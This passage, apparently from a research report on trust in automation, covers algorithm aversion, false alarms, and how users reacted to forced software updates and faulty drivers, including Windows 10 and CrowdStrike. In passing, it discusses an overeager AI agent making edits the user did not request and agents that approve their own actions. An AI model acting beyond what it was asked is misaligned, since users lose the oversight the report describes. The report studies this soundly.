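The same researchers then looked for a way to keep people using an imperfect algorithm. In the first experiment of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 participants predicted the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a maths test. All of them learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group used the model's forecasts freely. The others had to choose between the model and their own judgement, on different terms:

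| What participants could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% |
| Change every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People who could change the model's forecasts were also more accurate than those who had to use them unchanged or not at all, mainly because more of them chose to use the model. They did not use all the control they had. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and only 39% of those allowed ten changes made all ten.

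In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts and found that it made no difference to how many chose the model. If people chose an adjustable model only because they thought they could improve its forecasts, more of them should have chosen it when they could make larger adjustments. Having some control therefore seems to matter in itself, as reactance theory would predict. In the last experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, kept their confidence in the algorithm after it erred and were more willing to use it again.

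This suggests that letting computer owners postpone a restart or refuse one driver could stop some owners from blocking updates altogether. Limits on that control also matter. Over repeated forecasts, people who could make only limited adjustments to a model's forecasts did better than people who could make unlimited ones, since most changes to a good model's forecasts make them worse. An operating system might similarly let owners choose when to install a security fix, but not whether to install it.

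The experiments don't show whether giving people control restores trust they have already lost. Participants knew how much control they would have before they chose the model, and the model never took anything away from them. A vendor that offers a new setting after forcing a change on its users is trying to win back people who may already be angry.

### False alarms and misses

Alarms can fail in two ways. They can warn of a danger that isn't there, which is a false alarm, or stay silent when there is one, which is a miss. According to Patton's summary, people usually stop relying on an alarm's silence if it often misses dangers, and respond more slowly or not at all if it often gives false alarms.

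Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of misses and false alarms. Students did an on-screen tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automated alarm. Misses mainly made them less willing to rely on the alarm's silence. False alarms had this effect too, and also made students less responsive when the alarm sounded. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did.

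A permission prompt is a kind of alarm, although it usually signals only that an action could be risky. A prompt before a harmless command is like a false alarm, and a harmful command that runs without a prompt is like a miss. By analogy, constant prompts should make people careless about prompts, and an unannounced deletion should make them watch the agent even when it isn't asking for permission. If both happen, the user has little reason to judge an action's risk by whether a prompt appears.

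Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted this. Rumours that an agent's prompts are pointless might instead make people slower to respond to them.

Evidence from real work gives some reason for doubt. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) analysed nearly 500 alerts warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Almost half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. In many cases, controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

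The controllers could watch the aircraft on radar and judge an alert for themselves, which the students mostly could not do. This suggests that false alarms do less harm to oversight by experts who can see what is going on. A programmer who understands a shell command and knows the folder it affects is in a similar position, while a person who can't read the command must rely on the prompt alone. However, the comparison between centres was observational, and the centres may have differed in other ways, such as how busy their controllers were.

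### Apologies and explanations

Once trust has fallen, a system can try to repair it. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested an apology on 30 students at Virginia Tech. The students built a wall of foam bricks and asked a four-legged robot to fetch the bricks they lacked. In a second task, the robot counted the bricks left in a storage area. After each failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

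| Point in the experiment | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the first task and 38% in the second. After one failure, 90% of participants would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, but after two failures only 63% would.

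Every participant received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have recovered without it. Being asked to rate the robot again right after it apologised may have raised some scores. Answers to the separate questions also suggest that the apology did more for the robot's manner than for its perceived competence. In the delivery task, warmth ratings returned to the high 70s, while competence and consistency ratings reached only the low 60s. That was reasonable, because the robot had apologised but had not yet performed any better.

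*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group. The study's 38 participants played a firefighting game for about 20 minutes with a robot teammate, whose help they needed to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when called. Half of the participants saw only a message that it was busy, while the other half learned that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both groups, the robot returned after 30 seconds and the game went on as before.

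On a scale from 1 to 10, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without the explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it, so the explanation made little difference at first. By the end of the game, the group without an explanation had regained about half of its lost trust as the robot returned to work, reaching 6.21, and the group with one had regained nearly all of it, reaching 7.89.

A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed less benefit from the explanation. Scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The evidence for the explanation therefore comes mainly from the ratings during the game. The explanation was also unusually good, since few people would object to a robot saving a life, and a vendor that changes a default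 to cut its own costs has a less persuasive one.

### Unrequested acts

The firefighting robot's refusal resembles an unrequested change more than a pump's failure does. The robot was able to help but did something else, which raised doubts about whether it shared the player's goals. Webb and colleagues designed the refusal as a test of integrity for this reason. Still, the robot failed to do what the player asked, and the refusal was obvious at once. An overeager agent does more than the user asked, and the user may not notice an extra edit for days.

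*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating requested from unrequested help. In the experiment, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the error, either because the adviser had asked it to check or because it was monitoring the conversation automatically. In other versions, there was no AI and the adviser found the error by consulting a rule book. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

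The adviser's errors lowered participants' trust in the adviser and their willingness to use that adviser again. Participants did not trust the AI more for having caught the errors. Their trust in the AI, in the adviser and in the two as a team did not differ significantly between cases where the AI acted on request and cases where it acted automatically. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by factors of 3.7 to 6.7, which is moderate evidence that automatic help did not lower trust.

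Unrequested help was especially likely to be welcome here because the AI was always right and pointed out problems without changing anything of the participant's. Participants were also judging an intervention in someone else's work, since the adviser was the one who could have asked for the AI's help. An adviser might have felt differently if the AI had exposed their mistakes in front of a student.

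Other features of the experiments make them hard to apply to updates and agents. Most participants were students or paid volunteers who could lose a few dollars at most. The 40 memory tests in the study by Yang and colleagues typically took about nine minutes. Lee and Moray's experiment lasted three days, but people use an operating system for years. Participants were also limited to the responses the experimenters provided. They could rate their trust or choose manual control, but they could not, for example, search online for a way to block an update.

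Reactions may be stronger outside the laboratory, because people have more to lose and may resent a change to something they own. Reactions may also be weaker, because people may not notice a change, may have no good alternative, or may forget about it once the system has worked well for a few months. The general pattern of trust falling quickly and recovering slowly is therefore more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the size of any particular drop.

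In theory, an edit the user didn't ask for can lower their trust in an agent even when the edit is correct. To test this, an experimenter would have to independently vary whether an edit is correct and whether the user asked for it. They would then have to let people keep using the agent on their own files, and record whether they read its changes more carefully, restricted what it could edit, or stopped using it.

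## Interviews, surveys and computer logs from people who live with automatic updates

People have received software updates on their own computers for decades, so researchers can study reactions to unrequested changes without staging any. They have interviewed and surveyed users, and one team compared users' answers with logs from their computers. None of these researchers controlled which updates people received, so their studies are better evidence of how people reason about updates than of what a bad update causes.

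### Refusing updates after a bad one

Vaniea and colleagues interviewed 37 Windows 7 users, all graduate students at Michigan State University with no technical training. The students gave three main reasons for not installing updates. Some feared surprise changes to the interface. Some didn't understand what a program did, so they saw no point in updating it. Others had a program that worked and didn't want to risk changing it.

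A participant called Rachel (all the names are pseudonyms) gave the first reason. She worried about iTunes updates because Apple was "always reconfiguring the layout", and she wanted the company to leave the program alone. Like the user in the learning model, she predicted the next update from earlier ones, but she judged those only by how they changed the layout. No participant connected iTunes with security, although the program displays web pages in its store and Apple had fixed 163 vulnerabilities in version 10.7 alone.

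Java illustrates the second reason. Other programs need Java to run, but people rarely open it themselves, so they mainly noticed its update prompts. Early in 2013, shortly before the interviews, four Java updates came out in six weeks to fix serious security flaws. One participant, Amy, had deleted Java and then found that a website needed it. She was willing to reinstall it but planned to delete it again at the next update prompt. Releasing so many urgent fixes so close together may have made people less willing to install them.

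The third reason came up with Adobe Reader, a PDF viewer. A participant called David ignored its update requests because his current version let him read, which was all he needed. Some participants did keep their antivirus software up to date. This is a kind of functional specificity, but it is based on the programs' purpose rather than their risk, and attackers also get into computers through media players and document viewers.

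Vaniea and colleagues call updates "user cumulative" because someone who refuses one update to a program often refuses later ones too. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require security fixes to be separate from new features where feasible. This would help these users only if they could tell the two apart, and Vaniea and colleagues found that most users did not.

*Tales of Software Updates* (Vaniea and Rashidi, 2016) reports that 8 of the 24 iTunes users in the earlier study stopped updating the program after its interface changed. The participants were students at one university, not a random sample. Even if they had been, 8 out of 24 would be compatible with a true share from about 18% to 53%.

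### Delaying is more common than giving up

In a larger survey, Vaniea and Rashidi asked 307 people in the United States, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, to tell two contrasting stories about updates. Of the 592 usable stories, only 25 described someone who stopped updating altogether, while 88 described someone who delayed an update or skipped it for a later one. Even after a bad experience, people were open to installing future updates, though some wanted to read about them first.

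Permanent refusal, which the learning model predicts after early bad luck, may therefore be fairly unusual. But the counts are only a rough guide, because the survey asked for memorable experiences rather than typical ones. The respondents were also more technically skilled than most people, and over a quarter had worked in a high-tech job.

The stories divided into six stages, and people could run into trouble at any of them:

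| Stage | What the user does | Example of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Learns of the update from a prompt, the news or the installation itself | A woman could not tell whether a prompt was genuine |
| Deciding | Installs, delays or refuses | Reviews warned that an app would lose its recording feature |
| Preparation | Makes a backup or frees disk space | A phone owner had to delete apps to make room |
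| Installation | Waits, and often restarts | A golfer missed a friend's call during a 20-minute update |
| Troubleshooting | Repairs a failed installation or restores settings | A gamer had to download every game again |
| Afterwards | Uses the new version | A new phone system froze apps |

Some people turned automatic updating off after a single incident. One respondent was in the middle of a well-paid online task when Windows 8 restarted the computer. The update took about an hour, and the task expired before it finished. The respondent then looked up how to turn off automatic updates. Others used workarounds. One person's phone was due to install a system update as soon as it connected to Wi-Fi, so its owner, who had heard bad reports, found out how to force the updater to stop. Another respondent, angry that Adobe had disabled an old version of its Flash video software, altered the Firefox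 browser to block Adobe's updates and run the old version anyway.

Trust influenced people's decisions, but so did habit and a lack of choice. Of the 242 people whose first story was about installing an update, 118 said they always install updates, 90 said they trusted the company and 58 said they had no choice. They could give more than one reason. Among the 61 who had not installed the update, the most common reason, given by 17, was that they were satisfied with the current version. Thirteen said they did not trust the update.

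People who skipped an update because of bad reviews tended to remember the decision as a good one, since they believed they had escaped a problem. They may have been right, but they could not find out whether the update would have worked on their own device. The hot stove effect is harder to correct in these cases because refusing the update feels like a success.

*Quantifying Users' Beliefs about Software Updates* (2018) surveyed two online samples to measure how common such complaints are. About 40% of people thought updates often or always required unnecessary restarts. Beliefs about whether updates are necessary formed a separate group from beliefs about how much trouble they cause. Convincing people that an update is necessary may therefore do little to make it seem less of a nuisance.

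### What the logs showed

Surveys and interviews depend on people knowing what their computers do and remembering their own actions. In *Out of the Loop*, Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014) checked this with 37 students. While one researcher interviewed each student, another ran a script that collected update settings and logs from the student's laptop. The detailed logs covered six months on average.

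By default, Windows 7 downloaded an update and showed a brief notice. If the user had not installed the update by 3 a.m., the computer installed it automatically, either then or when the user next switched the computer on. If the update needed a restart, a ten-minute countdown appeared. The user could postpone the restart by up to four hours but could not cancel it.

Most of the students were wrong about how their own computers were set:

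| What the student believed | What the computer was set to do | Students |
|---|---|---|
| It announces updates but doesn't install them | Install automatically | 14 |
| It downloads updates, then asks before installing | Install automatically | 5 |
| Automatic updates are off | Install automatically | 4 |
| Automatic updates are on | Install nothing automatically | 2 |
| The correct setting | Install automatically (8) or only announce updates (4) | 12 |

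The five students in the second row were nearly right, because they usually installed updates themselves before the 3 a.m. deadline. Some students were also wrong about how soon they installed updates. Altogether, 28 of the 37 misunderstood something about updating on their computer.

Wash and colleagues could also compare what 35 of the students intended with what their computers had done, and 21 of them had not got what they wanted. Twelve had computers that were more secure than they intended. One student, Will, thought he had turned off automatic updates, which made his computer very slow, but they were still on by default and had all been installed. The other nine had less secure computers than they intended. Six of those nine meant to install updates as soon as it was convenient, but the computer usually installed them automatically first.

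If the controls had worked as people wished, some of these computers would therefore have been safer and others less safe. The study is too small to show which group is larger. Even if the two groups were equally common, about two in three samples of 21 would split 12 to 9 or more unevenly.

The logs are also a reason to treat the interviews with caution. A student called James described postponing an update because he was about to watch a film over a meal, yet he had manually installed every update on his computer within 24 hours of its download. The log analysis covered only Microsoft's updates, so what the students said about refusing iTunes updates rests on their memory. Some of them may have updated sooner than they thought.

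### How hidden automation weakens oversight

Wash and colleagues suggest that the students understood so little partly because Windows gave them few decisions to make. People learn how a system works by making choices, seeing the results and looking up what they don't know. Windows 7 handled most updates in the background, and its settings were hard to find. Users still had to make a few decisions, such as when to restart and whether to keep automatic updating on, but they had almost no practice.

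Misunderstanding update settings weakens oversight even when the automation works well. A student called Nicole thought her computer installed updates automatically, but automatic updating was off. She had no reason to look for missing security fixes. The 14 students who expected only announcements made the opposite mistake, so they would not think to blame a new fault on an update they believed they had never installed.

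The table of settings offers some support for this explanation. Four of the six students whose computers were not on the default setting understood their setting correctly, compared with 8 of the 31 on the default, or 13 if we include the five who were nearly right. But people who already understand updates are more likely to change the setting. A fair test would randomly assign people to manual or automatic updating and measure what they know some months later.

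People did not need to understand automatic updates to control them, and understanding did not guarantee control. Rachel knew that her computer installed updates automatically but felt that it was forcing them on her. A student called Brittany wrongly thought that her computer only announced updates, yet she managed to install nearly all of them at convenient times. A better explanation of the system would have helped Nicole but done little for Rachel, who wanted a choice. An agent that approves most of its own actions might create a similar problem, because its user would get little practice at judging the few decisions that remain.

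### Controls that few people know about

Windows 10 took away more of users' choices, but Microsoft later added "active hours", a daily period in which the computer will not restart for an update. Morris, Becker and Parkin surveyed 93 users of the home edition in the United Kingdom for *An analysis of perceptions and support for Windows 10 Home Edition update features* (2020). Only 28% knew that active hours existed.

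The default period ran from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., which suits an office. Computerworld's *Researchers rip Microsoft over Windows 10 update restarts* reported that only three of the 93 participants used their computers solely within those hours, and all but six typically used them on weekday evenings. Among those who knew about the setting, 38% had kept the default even though they knew it did not suit them. Of all participants, 47% had experienced unexpected restarts.

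An unexpected restart can destroy work. Morris and colleagues tested 47 common applications and found that 21 lost unsaved data when Windows restarted, while only two let the user carry on exactly as before. Someone who leaves a document open in the evening without knowing about active hours is relying on default hours set for a different work schedule.

Many participants also misunderstood what updates do and how often they come. According to Computerworld, 87% said that updates add features at least occasionally, but only 71% thought they fix problems. Nearly half thought updates came every two months or less often, though there are usually two or three a month. In the researchers' own test, a monthly update took 12 minutes and a feature update took nearly two and a half hours. Windows gave no estimate of the time, and such weak feedback makes an automation surprise more likely. Half of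 participants agreed that they grew more concerned the longer an update took, and a worried owner might switch the computer off halfway through.

Participants who reported bad experiences with updates felt less able to control them. This could be the resignation that reactance theory predicts. But people who know about fewer of the controls may also suffer more unexpected restarts, and people who feel powerless may remember more of their experiences as bad. A survey that asks everyone once, after the event, can't separate these explanations.

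Overall, though, participants viewed updates positively. According to gHacks' *Windows 10 Update Study*, 53% said updating was easier in Windows 10 than in earlier versions, and 8% said it was harder. Forty-three percent reported fewer interruptions than before, and 21% reported more. Many people evidently appreciate having less to do, even if they dislike some of the restarts.

The survey may overstate how satisfied people are, because it left out anyone who had avoided Windows 10 Home. One reader who commented on the gHacks article, for example, still used Windows 7 and had not updated it since October 2016, when Microsoft began bundling its monthly patches. Participants also compared the new system with their memories of an old one.

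Microsoft has since given home users more control. In April 2019, it announced that every edition of Windows 10, including Home, would get an extended ability to pause updates (TechPowerUp, 2019). In May 2026, a Windows 11 user with the screen name Annoyed Microslop Customer asked on Microsoft's help site how to stop forced restarts permanently. A moderator suggested widening the active hours, a setting that most of the 2019 participants had never heard of.

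### Who turns automatic updates off

Bad experiences with automatic updates also led some Android users to disable them, according to the summary of Mathur and Chetty (2017) by Li, Rogers and colleagues in *Keepers of the Machines* (2019). *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) reports, from the same work, that people who disable automatic updates may tolerate less risk and trust apps less.

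This complicates the hot stove account, since caution and bad luck could both lead people to refuse updates. A cautious person may turn updates off after a small problem that a more relaxed person would ignore. Cautious people may also remember small problems better, which would make the link between bad experiences and refusal look stronger than it is.

To find out how much a bad update changes behaviour, researchers would need records of how quickly people installed updates before and after it, and the same records for similar people who did not receive it. Without these, they couldn't tell whether someone who says "I stopped because of that update" is right, or was always reluctant to update and now blames the update.

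The problems that the Windows students described also occur with other products. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) describes research in which unclear update notices and compatibility problems confused owners of smart-home devices, who would have benefited from clearer communication and a choice between manual and automatic updates. It also describes a 2019 Spotify update that removed features and disrupted how people organised their music. These accounts don't show how many people respond by refusing updates.

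### Trying a quieter design

If people refuse updates because updating is unpleasant, a better design might change their minds. For *They Keep Coming Back Like Zombies* (2016), Mathur, Engel and colleagues first interviewed 30 Windows, Mac and Linux users. Twenty-two complained about badly timed notices, which one compared to zombies because they came back after every dismissal. Nineteen put off updates they thought would require a restart, and 19 preferred updates from sources they trusted.

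The researchers then built a mock-up of a new update system for Macs. It showed a small icon instead of repeated reminders and installed each update silently unless the user cancelled it within a waiting period, such as 24 hours. Users could look up what kind of change an update would make, how long it would take, how other people rated it and whether it might conflict with their other software.

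Twenty-two Mac users tried the mock-up. About half preferred it to existing systems because they expected fewer interruptions. The other half disliked the silent installation and wanted more involvement in updates, especially for programs they used often. They would accept silent updates from trusted vendors and for programs that had little effect on their work.

Half the participants failed to notice the icon, even though their first task was to look for updates. A right to cancel within 24 hours offers little protection to someone who never sees the notice. Interrupting people less therefore makes it harder for them to refuse a change in time. Mathur and colleagues suggest handling this trade-off program by program, with notices for software a person depends on and silent updates for the rest.

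After studying the students' logs, Wash and colleagues warned that easier controls might let people act on a wish to be less secure. Mathur and colleagues reply that people may have that wish only because updating is such a poor experience. If so, a better design would change what people want as well as what they can do. Mathur and colleagues' test can't settle this, because it recorded opinions about a mock-up and not whether people installed more updates on their own computers.

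### How professionals handle the same problem

System administrators, who look after an organisation's computers, also have plenty of trouble with updates. Li and colleagues surveyed 102 of them in the United States and interviewed 17. Of the 98 who answered the question, 96 had encountered a problematic update, and 42 encountered one at least every few rounds of updating. Yet 97 of the 102 regularly installed security updates, so a bad update evidently doesn't make most administrators refuse later ones.

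Installing updates is part of an administrator's job, but administrators also have ways to limit the damage updates can do. Of the 102 administrators, 83 tested updates in some way. The most common method, which 43 used, was to stage them. The administrator divides the machines into groups, updates the least important group or some volunteers first, and waits for problems to appear before moving on to the next. Thirty used machines or environments set aside for testing. If an update still caused trouble, 48 uninstalled it and 35 went back to an earlier copy of the system.

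Testing also helps administrators avoid the hot stove effect, because after an update breaks something they can try the next one on a spare machine, whereas a home user with one computer has to risk that computer.

Staging delays security fixes for later groups. One administrator left updates on unimportant machines for more than a month before installing them elsewhere. Administrators often left the servers that run the organisation's services until last, although outsiders can often reach these machines directly, which makes them targets for attackers.

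Even expert administrators show both of the failures that the learning model predicts. One had stopped updating the organisation's most important machines because the updates caused more trouble than they were worth. Another did no testing and called this "a poor habit", but had never had a problem with Microsoft's updates and so saw no reason to wait. Some also needed a manager's approval before they could install anything, unlike home users.

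Home users can wait for other people's reports instead of testing updates themselves. In the survey by Vaniea and Rashidi, one person always delayed Windows updates for a few days in case anyone reported bugs. Administrators also share information. Jenkins (2020) analysed 356 emails, sent between March and July 2018, from a mailing list where administrators helped one another with updates, mostly Microsoft's. Waiting works only if somebody else installs the update first, so if a vendor persuaded everyone to wait, it would discover faults in its updates later.

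## Forced operating-system upgrades and broken drivers, and what users did

Journalists, courts and vendors leave a public record when an unwelcome update reaches thousands or millions of people at once. Five such cases between 2014 and 2026 show how vendors responded and what tools users found or built to protect themselves. The records rarely include how many people reacted in a particular way.

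### The Windows 10 upgrade campaign

Microsoft offered Windows 10 free to owners of Windows 7 and 8.1 for one year from 29 July 2015. It installed an app called Get Windows 10 on millions of their computers, at first so that people could reserve a copy. According to Computerworld's *Microsoft breaks own design rules in dupe-the-user Windows 10 upgrade tactic*, the company then automatically downloaded the installation files to most eligible machines, and later scheduled the upgrade itself. By 23 March 2016 at the latest, it had also changed the red X in the corner of the upgrade notice so that clicking it approved the upgrade instead of cancelling the proposed action, as it had before.

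Someone who had refused the Windows upgrade for months by clicking the X on the prompt could now accept it with the same click, and Microsoft explained this only in a support document. Microsoft's own design guidelines prohibited giving the close button the same effect as "OK", and its security advice was to click the X to escape from a suspicious window. According to The Register's *No means no* (2016), Microsoft argued that acceptance was the default, so people who closed the prompt were agreeing.

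Many people did want the upgrade. Microsoft wrote in *Making it easier to upgrade to Windows 10* (2015) that customers contacted support most often to ask how to get it. Farhang (2018) reports that Windows 10's market share rose from zero to 37.7% by August 2016, while the combined share of Windows 7 and 8 fell from 89.3% to 55.9%. These figures don't distinguish willing upgraders from unwilling ones.

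Some people installed tools to block the upgrade. In July 2015, Microsoft had provided settings for refusing it, but users could reach them only through the registry, a database of Windows settings, or through a policy editor that some machines lacked. The programmer Steve Gibson wrote a free tool that changed the settings for them. The tool's web page, GRC's *Never10*, showed 3,233,047 downloads by August 2026. That is about 1% of the 300 million devices that ran Windows 10 in May 2016, according to a Microsoft figure in Fortune's *Sneaky Microsoft Windows 10 updates raise ruckus* (2016). The comparison is rough because people kept downloading the tool for years after the free offer ended, and many others may have used a different blocker.

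One of those blockers was GWX Control Panel. Its developer, Josh Mayfield, found that the setting for refusing the upgrade kept switching itself back on, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft continues using heavy-handed tactics to push Windows 10 upgrade*. Gibson had seen no details of such cases, but suggested on GRC's site that people had probably just hidden the update that installed the upgrade app, and hidden updates tend to come back. Mayfield warned on his blog, *Ultimate Outsider* (2015), that Microsoft could still install new software on any computer with Windows Update enabled, so no blocker could promise permanent protection.

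Some people turned off Windows Update altogether to avoid being upgraded to Windows 10, and lost the security fixes too. PCWorld's *Fearing forced Windows 10 upgrades, users are disabling critical updates* quotes several readers. One had kept updates off for five months because the update that installed the upgrade app kept reappearing. Another kept an outdated graphics card in the computer to make it incompatible with Windows 10. A third was looking up how to install Ubuntu, a free alternative to Windows.

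Security specialists had expected this. In February, Albrecht (2016), in *Don’t ruin our trust in the update process!*, warned that people might decline more updates or try to block them if companies used updates to promote their own business. *A Deep Dive*, from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), later reported that Microsoft's tactics had reduced trust in security updates and led some people to give them up. Neither source gives a count of such people. A plausible reason for their choice is that Microsoft sent the upgrade and the security fixes through the same channel, so the easiest way to refuse one was to refuse both.

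Some users went to court. Computerworld's *Customer wins $10K judgement from Microsoft over unauthorized Windows 10 upgrade* describes the case of Teri Goldstein, who ran a travel agency in California. An upgrade she had not approved repeatedly failed and left her computer almost unusable during her busiest months. She estimated her losses at $17,000, including two new computers. Microsoft offered her $150. She sued in small claims court for the maximum of $10,000 and won, and Microsoft dropped its appeal, citing the cost of further litigation.

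In 2017, three people filed a proposed class action against Microsoft in Chicago. One of them, Stephanie Watson, said her hard drive had failed after Windows 10 installed itself without her express approval, according to Courthouse News. Another said he had clicked "no" on daily pop-ups for months. Microsoft replied that customers could have refused the upgrade, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Class action claims Windows 10 upgrade damaged computers*.

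In Germany, a consumer organisation got Microsoft to sign a promise not to download the files for a new operating system without the user's consent. BornCity's *Forced Windows 10 Upgrades* points out that the free upgrade offer had already ended by then, so the promise had little immediate effect.

Public complaints brought a faster response. At the end of June 2016, Microsoft announced a new notice with a clear option to decline, and clicking the X would only dismiss it for a few days. The free offer ended a month later. In December, Microsoft's marketing chief, Chris Capossela, called the campaign "too aggressive" and said the company had known within hours that the red X went too far, according to iTnews' *Pushy Windows 10 upgrade a ‘lowlight’ of Microsoft’s year*. By Computerworld's dates, though, clicking the X had counted as consent for at least three months before Microsoft announced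 the change.

### A driver that disabled counterfeit chips

Microsoft's update service can also deliver changes that another company wants. FTDI, a Scottish chipmaker, sells chips that let computers communicate over USB with devices such as hobbyists' circuit boards. Counterfeits are common, and some carry FTDI's logo. In October 2014, Windows Update began distributing a new FTDI driver that disabled the counterfeits.

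Every USB device stores a manufacturer number and a product number, which Windows uses to choose a driver. *FTDI Drivers and Counterfeit Chips*, by the electronics retailer SparkFun, explains that the new driver set the product number in a counterfeit chip's permanent memory to zero, so the device stopped working on every computer, whatever its operating system. If the owner restored the number, a computer with the new driver would erase it again. When someone plugged the chip into a different USB port, Windows could download the driver without telling them.

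FTDI's driver disabled counterfeit chips deliberately. Hackaday's *FTDI Screws Up, Backs Down* (2014) reports that a programmer disassembled the driver and found code that zeroed counterfeits but left genuine chips alone. FTDI was trying to stop counterfeiting, but the people whose devices broke had often bought them in good faith. They included developers who thought their chips were genuine, according to Techdirt's *IP Is No Excuse*. There is no public count of the devices affected.

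Owners could return to an older driver, and most could restore the product number with a utility FTDI offered to manufacturers, according to *FTDI still bricking chips?*. Owners had to find the cause before they could use either remedy. A Hackaday reader described a friend whose vinyl cutter had stopped working. After a long search, the friend traced the fault to a fake FTDI chip, failed to revive it and replaced it with a genuine one. SparkFun advised people who suspected they had counterfeit chips to avoid updating their drivers.

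Several readers who designed electronics said they would stop using FTDI chips. One argued that he could not guarantee that every chip from his suppliers was genuine, and that customers would blame him if their devices failed. Another wondered what FTDI might put in its next driver. Trust theory predicts that doubts about a company's purpose will spread in this way. Avoiding the chips was not necessarily disuse, since a designer who can't reliably detect counterfeits has good reason to prefer a supplier whose drivers tolerate them. Other readers defended FTDI and blamed the counterfeiters. We can't tell from these comments whether FTDI's sales fell.

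FTDI withdrew the driver within days. Its chief executive, Fred Dart, promised a replacement that would still reject fake chips but not directly affect users' hardware, according to The Register's *FTDI yanks chip-bricking driver from Windows Update, vows to fight on* (2014). Microsoft confirmed that FTDI had removed two driver versions, but declined to say whether it had a policy on companies using drivers to enforce their intellectual property.

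A later driver made counterfeit chips send the text "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!" to whatever equipment they were connected to. Hackaday's *FTDI Drivers Break Fake Chips, Again* (2016) points out that this undocumented feature could break some products as well. Someone who had refused FTDI's drivers since 2014 would have avoided the problem, and in this case would have been right to expect further trouble from the company after one bad experience.

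### Files deleted in October 2018

The FTDI driver worked as designed, but Microsoft's October 2018 update to Windows 10 deleted some users' files by mistake, because of code the company had added to address a complaint.

Windows lets people move a standard folder, such as Documents, to another place, for example from a full C drive to drive D. After an update earlier in 2018, people who had done this complained of empty duplicate folders, so Microsoft wrote code to remove them. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that this code, in combination with another change, deleted the original folder even if it still contained files. A person who had redirected Documents to drive D but left old files on drive C lost those files.

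Microsoft put the losses at 1 in 10,000 installations. It stopped the rollout after two days, apologised, and offered free help with recovery, though it could not guarantee success. It advised people with missing files to use the computer as little as possible. Microsoft sent a corrected version to volunteer testers on 9 October, and its *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018) announced a wider release on 13 November.

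Testers had reported missing files months before the original release. Engineers read the reports but confused them with a known, harmless problem, according to Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped*. The harmless problem occurred when Windows signed people into a temporary account after an update, so their files seemed to be missing but were safe in their usual account. Microsoft then let testers rate the severity of a problem so that it could spot serious faults even when few people reported them.

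At that stage, only people who had clicked "Check for updates" could get the update, but the button's label did not make clear that checking could install a new version of Windows. In 2019, Microsoft separated the two actions, so that "Check for updates" would cover the monthly fixes and a new "Download and install now" option would install a new version, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 10 Update User Control* (2019). *Improving the Windows 10 update experience*, a post on a Microsoft forum, adds that the company would start installing a new version automatically only when the existing one was close to losing support.

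For most people, the file deletions were no reason to refuse the update. If lost files take 40 hours to replace, a 1 in 10,000 risk means an average loss of about 14 seconds. The risk was concentrated among people who had redirected a folder and left files in the old location. But a user who heard about the deletions would not know the rate or whether their own folders were at risk.

The episode also gave people a reason to wait before checking for updates, because those who checked early took a risk that others avoided. If early users learn to wait, vendors will find faults later. Microsoft did not say in its account whether the people who lost files became slower to update.

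### CrowdStrike and the limits of staging

Professional administrators limit such damage by staging updates, but staging did not prevent the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that organisations install to detect attacks. Its sensor runs in the core of Windows, where a serious fault can crash the whole computer.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty file for its Falcon security software, then withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Because large organisations use Falcon, the failure disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

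CrowdStrike distributed two kinds of update. The first was new versions of the sensor, which contained new program code. Customers could install the latest version or stay one or two versions behind, and could choose differently for different groups of machines. The second, "Rapid Response Content", was data that the existing sensor used to detect suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike sent this to all customers quickly so that they could detect new attacks.

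CrowdStrike confirmed in its preliminary review of the incident that the faulty file was Rapid Response Content, which customers' staging settings did not cover. An organisation could keep every machine two sensor versions behind and still have them all crash at once. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, alleged in a lawsuit that it had turned off automatic updates from CrowdStrike but received the file anyway.

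The file contained data rather than program code, but it made the sensor check a twenty-first input value when the sensor had received only 20. The sensor tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have used, which crashed both the sensor and Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because of a bug.

Administrators who thought that staging protected them misunderstood their controls, much like the student who wrongly believed that her laptop installed updates automatically. Claude Code's rewind command has a similar gap, since it does not reverse changes made by shell commands. A user who doesn't know this may rely on rewind and give the agent more freedom than is safe.

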